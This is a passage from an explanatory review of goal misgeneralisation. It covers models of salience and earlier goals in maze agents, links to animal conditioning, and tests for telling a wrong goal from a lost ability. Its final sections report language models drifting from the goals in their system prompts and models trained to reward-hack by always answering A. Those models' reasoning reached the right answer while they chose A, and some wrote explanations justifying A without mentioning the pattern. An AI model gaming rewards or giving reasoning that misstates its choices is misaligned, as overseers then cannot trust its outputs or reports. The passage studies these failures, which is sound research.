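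This reconciliation is plausible but untested. The two groups also used different convolutional networks, and nobody has trained one network on both sets of objects. Brown and Young's result does count against the general argument that a network must prefer colour because its input contains colour directly. They also cite earlier studies that agree with it, in which convolutional networks trained to classify images relied more on shape than on colour.

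### What remains of an earlier goal

Brown and Young found that an agent's earlier preferences persisted through a second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalised either feature, because the blue diamond was no longer there.

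Most agents ignored most of the test objects, but those trained to pursue a greater variety of features went after more of them.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before. But it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, even though the cross is the most salient feature in the experiment. Since the agent already pursued red objects, it could find the red cross without learning much about its shape. The training curves of some agents support this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

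The order of the two goals mattered when they shared a feature. Agents often valued the cross much less if it was part of the second goal than if it was part of the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Ten numbers in place of a network

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that they call latent policy gradients. Their agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters. The model replaces them with ten numbers, called latent variables, and calculates how training would change these numbers if they controlled the agent's choices. It has three main parts:

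- φ describes an object. It has ten entries, one for each colour and shape in the experiment, with a 1 for each of the object's two features and a 0 for the rest.
- w contains the ten latent variables, which change during training.
- S is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table that converts w into a value for each feature. The entries on its diagonal mainly determine how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. The other entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another.

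An object's value, V = φ·Sw, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If the maze contains only that object, the model's agent reaches it with probability σ(V) = 1/(1 + e^−V). If there are two objects with values V₁ and V₂, and the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the first with probability σ(V₁ − V₂).

In simulated training, w changes in small steps that increase

P + τh(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is largest when P is one half. The number τ sets how much weight the randomness gets. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing for as long as training continued, because a higher value always makes success a little more likely.

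The derivative of this sum with respect to P is 1 + τ log((1 − P)/P). Since P = σ(V), the logarithm equals −V, so the derivative is 1 − τV. This is positive while V is below 1/τ and zero at 1/τ, so training raises the value of the goal to 1/τ and no further.

The values of w for which the goal is worth exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in ten dimensions. Without a distractor, each training step moves w at a right angle to this hyperplane, so w ends at the nearest point on it. Mathematicians call this a projection. The result is

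w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where Sᵀφ is the direction of the steps and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is its squared length. The numerator, 1/τ − φ·Sw, is how far the goal's value falls short when the stage begins. If the agent already values one of the goal's features, the shortfall is small and there is little left for the other feature to gain. A second stage of training is another projection, which starts from wherever the first one ended.

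### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. Suppose S is diagonal, with a salience of 2 for each shape and 1 for each colour. Let w start at zero and 1/τ be 5.

The agent first trains on a red cross. The direction of the steps is 2 for the cross and 1 for red, so its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The goal starts with a value of 0, so its shortfall is 5 and the multiplier is 5/5 = 1. The latent variables become 2 for the cross and 1 for red. Multiplying these by the saliences again gives a value of 4 for the cross and 1 for red. The cross has twice the salience of red but four times the value, because salience counts both when the agent learns and when it chooses.

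If this agent later has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the cross has a value of 4 and the ring has a value of 1. When the agent reaches one of them, the probability that it is the cross is σ(3), or about 0.95. Training never rewarded the cross more than red, so the difference comes entirely from salience.

Now suppose the agent trains on a blue cross in a second stage. The cross is already worth 4, so the shortfall is only 1. The multiplier is 1/5 = 0.2, which adds 0.8 (0.2 × 2²) to the value of the cross and 0.2 (0.2 × 1²) to the value of blue. The resulting values are as follows.

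| Training | Cross | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row shows all three effects of earlier training. The value of the repeated feature rises from 4 to 4.8. Blue reaches only 0.2, compared with 1 in a new agent. Red stays at 1 because the second stage never changes it. Although this agent most recently earned its reward from a blue object, it will choose a red ring over a blue one with probability σ(0.8), or about 0.69.

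In the same calculation, the order of training matters. If the agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the diamond ends with a value of 4 and the cross with 3.2. Reversing the order swaps these values. With two goals that share no feature, such as a red diamond and a blue cross, the projections don't interfere and the order makes no difference, which matches what Brown and Young observed.

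### How well the model predicts real agents

Brown and Young fitted the saliency matrix, τ and a common starting value for w to the agents' choices. That makes 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices on a scale where zero is perfect, and compared the model with simpler versions of itself:

| Version | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
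| Only the last stage of training counts | 0.204 |
| Training on one feature never affects another | 0.177 |
| The order of the stages is ignored | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible if feature values simply add up | 0.125 |

The full model covers about 89% of the distance between random guessing and the best result that any model with additive feature values could achieve. It correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for 88% of the pairs with a clear preference. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79%.

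The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its mismatch on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing. A designer could in principle use such a model to compare training plans before carrying them out.

The effect of order was small. A version that ignores the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, while the version that ignores the first stage did much worse. Knowing what an agent trained on is therefore far more informative than knowing the order, at least with only two stages. Brown and Young add that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

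The fitted numbers also reproduce the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If w starts at zero, the cross shape accounts for about 67% of the value of a red cross, while the diamond shape accounts for only about 44% of the value of a red diamond. The color red accounts for the rest. The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.4, well below the 5 in the worked example, which means the real agents were less decisive than the imaginary one.

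### The same rule in animal learning

Psychologists had already studied how animals learn from several cues at once. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a signal, such as a noise, comes before an outcome, such as a shock. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how experiments in the late 1960s challenged the long-held assumption that pairing the signal with the outcome was enough for learning. These experiments included Leon Kamin's work on two effects called overshadowing and blocking.

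In overshadowing, an animal that always meets two cues together learns mostly about the more salient one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The smell is easier to perceive, so the squirrel learns to find the fruit by smell. When the season ends and the smell is gone, the squirrel fails to recognise the tree.

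In blocking, what an animal has already learned about one cue keeps it from learning much about another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Kamin first taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. The rats learned little about the light, although it predicted the shock as well as the noise did. Psychologists had usually explained such results by attention, assuming that animals don't learn about cues they ignore. Kamin suggested instead that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them, and that the shock didn't surprise these rats because the noise had led them to expect it.

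Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this idea into an equation. In the form given in *How common is a common error term*, the strength V of a cue changes on each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, λ is the total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that the important step was to calculate a single error from all the cues together, rather than a separate error for each. Once one cue predicts the outcome, the shared error is close to zero and no other cue can gain much strength.

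Brown and Young's model has nearly the same form. If S has entries only on its diagonal, and s is the salience of a feature of the goal, a small training step changes that feature's value by

s² × τP(1 − P) × (1/τ − V)

where V is the value of the whole goal, the sum of its features' values. This is the Rescorla-Wagner equation with α = s² and λ = 1/τ. The middle term acts as β, although it changes as the agent improves. Since it is the same for both of the goal's features, it affects how quickly they gain value but not how they share it.

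The red cross in the worked example thus shows overshadowing, with the cross getting 4 and red getting 1. The blue cross in the second stage shows only partial blocking, because the first stage had divided the value between two features. The cross alone was worth 4, which left 1 to learn. In Kamin's experiment, by contrast, the noise was the only signal in the first phase, so it could come to predict the whole shock.

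*Attention as Conditioning* (2025), a study of a simplified relative of the networks behind language models, supports the idea that the shared error produces blocking. It compares two learning rules mathematically. The rule that corrects a shared error, as the Rescorla-Wagner equation does, produces blocking, while the rule that strengthens an association by the same amount at every pairing does not.

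In simulations with *PALMS* (2026), a program for comparing models of conditioning, blocking appeared weaker when the added cue was more salient. The maze model behaves the same way. If blue in the worked example had a salience of 2 instead of 1, it would gain 0.5 in the second stage instead of 0.2.

Brown and Young took inspiration from Rescorla and Wagner's work, so the resemblance between the two models is not independent evidence for either. The evidence for Brown and Young's model is how well it fits their agents. The two models also describe different things, since the Rescorla-Wagner equation concerns what an animal expects and does not include actions.

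The comparison suggests an experiment. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes overexpectation, in which two cues that each predict a reward become weaker when the animal meets them together and gets only the usual reward. Together the cues predict more reward than the animal receives, so the error is negative. The maze model would predict the same weakening if a new goal combined two features that were together worth more than 1/τ. With a diagonal S and w starting at zero, this can't happen within two stages, and Brown and Young did not train for a third.

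### How far the results extend

The effects are less reliable in animals than the equation suggests. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) point out that overshadowing can weaken with longer training and that blocking depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 experiments on rodents, none of which produced blocking. Fabian Soto objected that theory predicts little blocking when both cues reach the same sense, as two sounds do. According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, ten of the 15 experiments used such cues, so his objection would not explain the other five failures.

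Longer training may matter for artificial agents too. In the maze model, learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, so further training on the same goal would not change how its features share that value. But Brown and Young mention other research suggesting that much longer training could make salience and earlier goals less important. They trained for 3 million steps per stage and did not test this.

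Assuming that the values of features add up may also be too simple. Configural theory, a rival account of conditioning, holds that animals learn about combinations of cues as wholes. Brown and Young tried a version of the model with values for pairs of features. Its mismatch was 0.161, lower than the 0.177 of the version in which features never affect one another, but higher than that of the full model. Combinations may therefore matter somewhat, or the extra terms may only compensate for the missing effects between features.

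Brown and Young used the same small convolutional network, algorithm and kind of maze for all their agents. Other features might be salient to a different network. Brown and Young single out algorithms that learn the values of actions, such as DQN, as a priority for further tests.

They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with a single random seed. They argue that the large number of related sequences partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for averages, such as the greater influence of shape, because differences between seeds should largely cancel out. The argument is weaker for individual cases, such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that two agents can differ substantially when only the seed changes.

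To use the model in another environment, a designer would also need a new saliency matrix, because the existing one has no entry for a yellow line or a piece of cheese. Estimating those entries would require training agents on the new objects and observing what the agents pursue when the features are separated.

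## Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

A mouse that misses the cheese earns the same low return whether it walks straight to the corner or wanders until time runs out. Someone watching can usually guess which happened, but people readily see purpose where there is none, so Langosco and colleagues adapted a formal test that Orseau, McGill and Legg had proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018).

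### Agents and devices

The test builds on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain what a thing does mechanically, or we can treat it as having beliefs and goals, and we should use whichever explanation predicts its behaviour better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. For the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

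Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. An agent, in their sense, chooses moves that are good for some goal. A device reacts to what it observes by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. An observer works out how probable the recorded path, τ, would be under each description. In Langosco and colleagues' notation, the two probabilities are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

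The first sum runs over possible goals, each expressed as a reward function R, and the second over possible devices d. The weights η are priors, which measure how plausible each goal or device was before anyone saw the path. If agents and devices were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a policy's return in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. The same calculation can be used to rank candidate goals, since the probability of a goal R given the path τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

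### One path worked through

In a gridworld, the candidate goals can be squares to reach. The test assumes that an agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the other moves. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. The test can therefore recognize an inefficient agent. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, it classifies a path as an agent's even though the path takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

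The devices receive as input only their last move and the kind of square that lies ahead in that direction. Six kinds of square and four moves give 24 possible inputs, so there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules for choosing the next move.

In an invented example that uses Orseau and colleagues' formulas, a mouse follows a winding corridor for 24 steps in a 20×20 maze, going two squares right, two up, two right and two down, three times over. If the goal is the square where it stops, each move was the single best one available. Averaged over ε, the probability of 24 best moves in a row is 1/25. If all 400 squares are equally plausible goals, this one goal contributes 1/(25 × 400) = 1/10,000 to p_agt.

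A device is less likely to produce this path. Six times, the mouse has just moved right and has a wall ahead. It turns up three times and down three times, and no rule based on the wall and the last move can predict which. This situation contributes a factor of 1/1,680 to the path's probability. The mouse responds consistently in each of the other five situations, which contribute 1/84 once and 1/20 four times. Multiplying the six factors gives a probability of about one in 23 billion for a device, so the path looks far more like an agent's.

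### The four paths in Langosco and colleagues' gridworld

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to the rule-generated paths described earlier, including the walk to the old goal and the memorised route that breaks down from an unfamiliar start. They report negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Reported probability of an agent |
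|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old goal after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has lost its way | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For each row, the probability of an agent is 1/(1 + eˣ), where x is the agent's number minus the device's. For the walk to the old goal, x is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, so the probability is only about one in eight million below 1. For the lost path, x is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.05. The reported 0.0674 would require x to be about 2.63. Rounding can explain this, because two numbers that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4.

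The lost path's 69 is also close to what random guessing would give. If a mouse picks one of four moves at random for 50 steps, the negative logarithm of its path's probability is 50 × log 4, or 69.3. Neither description predicts this path well, and the device description wins only by a small margin. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random steps, with 141.6 for a device and 144.1 for an agent. When their object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description predicted it well, with 18.0 against 37.5 for the agent description. A designer who gets "device" as the result should therefore check both numbers, because the word covers aimless wandering as well as a rigid habit.

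The last row of the table shows why the definition also has to include reward. The mouse that finds the goal wherever it is and the mouse that walks to the old goal are both clearly agents, and they differ only in their returns.

### Whether a little tuning would fix it

Shah and colleagues approach the problem through what the system could do. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean a small amount of further training or, for a language model, a different prompt. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then requires that, in the test setting, the model

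- is capable of the intended task,
- does not behave consistently with the intended goal, and
- does behave consistently with some other goal.

They illustrate capability with an imaginary assistant that books flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features: its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Its user, Alice, wants cheap, direct, daytime flights, but her past choices also fit weights that favour expensive night flights, as long as stops are penalised heavily enough. If the assistant has learned those weights, it can book the worst flight on a new list. It is still capable of choosing well, because changing the three weights would fix the problem. No change to the weights would make it capable of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

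The line is less clear for a neural network. Shah and colleagues don't say how quick "quickly" has to be, and they call the definition provisional. They chose their own examples using criteria that are easier to check. The model had to keep visible skills in the new setting and score nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task.

### Where the definitions disagree

The two definitions can give different answers for an agent that can't perceive its intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think many of their agents that trained on yellow lines looked for them only in the green colour channel. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, such an agent navigates skilfully to the gem. If the designers wanted it to find lines, this is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent gets little reward and its path looks purposeful. Under Shah and colleagues'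 definition, it is goal misgeneralisation if a little tuning makes the network respond to the red channel, but a capability failure if learning to see red lines takes as long as training a new agent.

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied may have a milder version of this problem. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a channel whose total activation is high when the mouse needs to go up to reach the cheese. When the cheese was in the region where it always lay in training, a value above 30 meant the cheese was almost certainly upwards, but the same value was less reliable when the cheese was elsewhere. Some of the mouse's trips to the corner may therefore come from poor perception. However, Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse by changing one activation, so it could walk to many other places. That suggests a little tuning would be enough,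 although editing an activation by hand differs from tuning.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a mouse in an empty 20×20 room walks along one wall from the left-hand corner to the right-hand one, past cheese in the middle. The path fits a device better than an agent, because "keep moving right" is a very simple rule. The formulas above give the 19 steps a probability of one in 1,540 for a device and about one in 8,000 for an agent. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition would therefore not count the walk as goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues' definition would, if a little tuning could send the mouse to the cheese, though they would probably consider the walk too trivial to be a good example.

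Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because an agent that can't see the cheese needs different training from one that sees it and walks past. Langosco and colleagues' definition is enough for judging how much damage an agent could do, because an agent that skilfully heads for the wrong object will reach it whether or not it could have learned to recognise the right one.

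### Several goals, one path

Any finite set of paths fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues accept this and consider it enough to show that one plausible proxy explains the behaviour. Shah and colleagues also accept that several goals can fit the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more radical objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about inferring what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent that may plan badly. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the first into the second, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

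A mouse that walks to the corner may have the goal of reaching it and plan well. It may also have the goal of avoiding the corner and always choose the worst move for that goal, or have no goal and act from fixed reflexes. Watching it in more mazes can't show which explanation is right, because each of these pairs of planner and reward produces the same moves in every maze. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd pairs are at least as simple as the sensible one, and that reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair that is about equally simple.

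The agents-and-devices test avoids this problem by assuming that an agent's mistakes are random, which excludes a mouse that systematically works against its own goal. For many purposes this does no harm. For example, a designer predicting where the mouse will go in the next maze can use any of the pairs, since they all predict the same moves.

The distinction matters when the designer plans to change the mouse. Better perception should send the mouse to the cheese if it wants the cheese but wrongly expects it in the corner, but will only get it to the corner faster if the corner is what it wants. Shah and colleagues' question about tuning is useful here because it concerns how the agent responds to a change, which no recording of its existing policy can show.

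### A list of goals that the analyst chooses

The agents-and-devices test considers only the goals on its list, with the weights that the analyst gave them. Orseau and colleagues show how much this can matter. In one of their paths, the object heads for a magenta balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to a green one. With the device description scoring 64.5, the result depends on what the analyst allows agents to do:

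- If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent description scores 92.1 and the path looks like a device's.
- If an agent may occasionally switch goals, it scores 30.3 and the path looks like an agent's.

Orseau and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because they set out to calculate a subjective probability, which is supposed to depend on the observer's background knowledge. But Langosco and colleagues use the probability to define a kind of failure, and they concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to find. Their own calculation did not allow for switching.

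The number of candidate goals on the list matters less than which goals are included. With equal weights, replacing 400 candidates with a million would reduce the agent explanation's lead by log 2,500, or about 7.8. That lead was 15.9 for the walk to the old goal, so the result would still favor an agent by about 3,000 to one. But if the list contained only squares and the mouse was chasing yellow objects, the test could misclassify a purposeful agent as a device.

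A list of goals can also be too broad. If it includes the goal of making exactly the moves the mouse made, every deterministic policy counts as perfectly goal-directed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring goals only over chosen variables, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese, and not over its actions. It mentions penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

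### When the calculation gets too large

To run the test, an analyst has to work out the best moves for every candidate goal. This is easy for 400 squares, but Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They didn't use the test on their CoinRun or maze agents.

MacDermott and colleagues offer a measure that may scale better. It compares how well two models predict an agent's moves. In one model the agent pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and in the other it moves at random. Gradient methods, like those used to train neural networks, find the best-fitting degree of competence and can also search for the goal. Suppose a mouse has to go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting cheese-seeking model assigns its moves an average log-probability of −0.50 and the random model assigns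 them −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to arise by chance.

In a 4×10 gridworld with a cliff, enlarging the rewarded area from one square to as many as four lowered the best policy's score on the measure for the actual reward, because more policies could do well by luck. Its score for whichever goal fitted best stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as it would if only those were rewarded. An agent can therefore score high for a narrower goal than the one its designers rewarded.

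In training, the measure would not distinguish an agent that seeks the corner from one that seeks the cheese, because both goals would score the same. MacDermott and colleagues say that the measure applies only to the situations the agent meets, and that telling true goals from spurious ones may require changing the environment. They also warn that the calculation may still take too much computation for large problems. Fixing one goal and comparing the agent's moves with the best ones for that goal takes less computation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this in gridworlds.

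### Habits that look like a goal

An agent may look as if it has a single goal when it doesn't. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed cases as exceptions when their maze network's behaviour didn't fit a goal of reaching either the corner or the cheese.

The agents-and-devices test can identify simple habits. For an object that turns whenever it meets a wall, the device description predicts the path much better than the agent description, by 20.1 to 45.6, even though the object might seem to want to avoid walls. The test is less reliable for complicated habits because its devices observe so little. A network that had memorised the right turn for hundreds of different-looking junctions would easily outperform them, and the test would classify it as an agent.

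Both definitions describe only behaviour, so a large enough collection of habits that brings the mouse to the corner from anywhere counts as a goal. A designer can test how far this description holds by blocking the mouse's usual route or starting it from an unfamiliar square. A mouse that seeks the corner should find another way there, while a mouse with only a few learned turns will get stuck. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining the network's internal workings may eventually give a firmer answer, but they consider behavioural tests more practical for now.

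### Designing the test

The formal calculation is rarely feasible, so most experimenters test for a wrong goal by separating the cue from the reward and scoring what the agent does. Several choices determine how much they can conclude.

Changing one thing at a time helps identify why an agent fails. If a designer moves the cheese and also enlarges the maze, a low return may come from either change. Moving only the cheese shows whether the mouse follows it. Moving the mouse's starting square as well, in a separate set of levels, can then show whether the mouse heads for the top right corner or for the far end of the maze. In CoinRun, a permeable wall similarly showed whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right.

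The true return alone can't show whether the agent kept its skills, so the designer should also score each run as if the proxy goal had been the real one:

| True return | Proxy return | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent learned the true goal |
| Low | High | The agent learned the proxy goal |
| Low | Low | The agent lost its ability, or follows a proxy that nobody listed |
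| High | High | The level doesn't separate the two goals |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this check on their agents. The agents performed well in levels where the two goals call for the same behaviour, so they could still navigate. In levels that separate the goals, the proxy returns mirrored the true returns, which indicates that the agents were pursuing the proxy rather than simply failing.

An agent can also reach the true goal by accident, and designers can estimate how often by testing a policy that cannot see the goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost as much reward as it had with a visible coin, which suggests that it had been hitting visible coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, did slightly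 better with a visible coin than their blind baseline did. Without such a baseline, a designer could take accidental successes in either experiment as evidence that the agent had partly learned to pursue the coin.

Finally, testing one agent is not enough, because agents trained with different random seeds can learn different goals. If Langosco and colleagues' 114 runs through the permeable wall were independent, their agent is unlikely to stop there more than about 3% of the time, but the runs don't show what an agent with another seed would do. Shah and colleagues trained ten CoinRun agents for each setting and ran each for 1,000 episodes. Reporting each agent's results separately is useful because an average success rate of 50% could mean that every agent reaches the coin half the time, or that half the agents always reach it and the rest never do.

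## Language models that follow cues from training or from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. It can steer an agent if a program describes the situation to it and carries out the move it writes. Unlike the mouse in the maze, a language model usually receives its goal in a text called the prompt, but it may still follow a cue instead.

A language model can learn to follow a cue from examples or past events in the prompt, from reinforcement learning on tasks where the cue accompanied the right answer, or from its pretraining text. Experimenters can control the prompt and their own reinforcement learning, but they rarely know what the pretraining text contained, so they can only guess which cues the model learned from it.

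### Examples in the prompt

In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. Gopher's weights didn't change during the test, so it could learn the task only from the prompt.

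Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for the value of 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user told it that 6 was 6.

In all ten examples, the computer asked a question before it answered, just as the cheese was always in the corner in training. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, so the examples were not the only indication of when to answer. Gopher could clearly do the sum, so its needless questions did not come from a lost ability.

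A short search found no repetition of this test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models often make the opposite mistake of asking too little. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on problems with missing information. The models asked for the information only about 25% of the time, and about 50% when the prompt told them to ask. These results don't show what such a model would do with 6 + 2, because it might still learn from ten examples to ask too much.

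The position of an answer can also be a cue. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always A. Accuracy on new questions fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote explanations that justified A without mentioning the pattern.

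### When past moves contradict the stated goal

The prompt of an agent that works for many steps usually includes a record of its earlier moves, which can act like examples. Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent's behaviour departs from the goal in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before everything else.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had built in 2025. The system prompt tells the model to maximise a fund's profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. No stock serves both aims. The researchers measured drift as

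0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M)/T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and T is the total budget. A fund with 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in low-emission stocks has a drift of 0.3.

Under this pressure, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted noticeably from the stated goal over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Within these ten additional steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, drifted too. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

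A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched.

These models may be continuing a pattern, as Gopher did. Menon and colleagues report that Arike and colleagues identified pattern-matching as the main cause of drift in earlier models. But Gopher's examples showed it how to do its task, while the trading record showed only what some agent had done, and the prompt still contained the right goal.

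In a third test, the system prompt asked for low emissions at first and for profit later. Most of the newer models noticed the change. When they took over a long record from GPT-4o-mini, they put new money into profitable stocks but often failed to sell the low-emission stocks already in the fund. Unclear instructions may explain part of this failure. GPT-5-mini drifted after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, but did not drift when the prompt explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already held.

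Obedience to the system prompt does not explain the differences between models very well either. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it readily inherited drift. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment.

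### When the right answer is always A

Mishra and colleagues used training instead of a prompt to teach models that the answer is always A. They turned 1,266 school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one training set, the right answer was always option A. The other set had the same questions and options in shuffled order.

The models were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Choosing the right option in the right format earned a reward. The reward was correct for every question, but a model that always chose A earned as much as one that solved the problems. In the terms used for the mazes, the share of distinguishing levels was zero.

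The test used 135 new problems with shuffled answers, so always choosing A would score about 25%. After training on the shuffled set, Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) scored about 67% and chose A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after shuffled training and 31% after always-A training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly still solved the problems after always-A training.

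A model's written reasoning can help show whether it has a wrong goal or has lost an ability. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost two dollars more than another, but it chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2.

Mishra and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning reached the right answer while its chosen option was wrong. They used two methods, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and another language model that judged the reasoning as a whole:

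| Model | Training | Counted by the program | Counted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled | 0.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Shuffled | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Always A | 19% | 66% |

The two methods' estimates differ too much to give a reliable rate, but both show a large rise. These models could still do much of the maths and chose A anyway, which fits goal misgeneralisation better than capability failure. The same conclusion does not follow for the smallest Qwen and Llama models, which showed no clear rise.

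The order of training may have contributed to the mismatch between the models' reasoning and their answers. At first, the models had to give only a letter. In the next stage they gave the answer before the reasoning, and in the last stage they gave the reasoning first. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before it had a chance to write out a solution.

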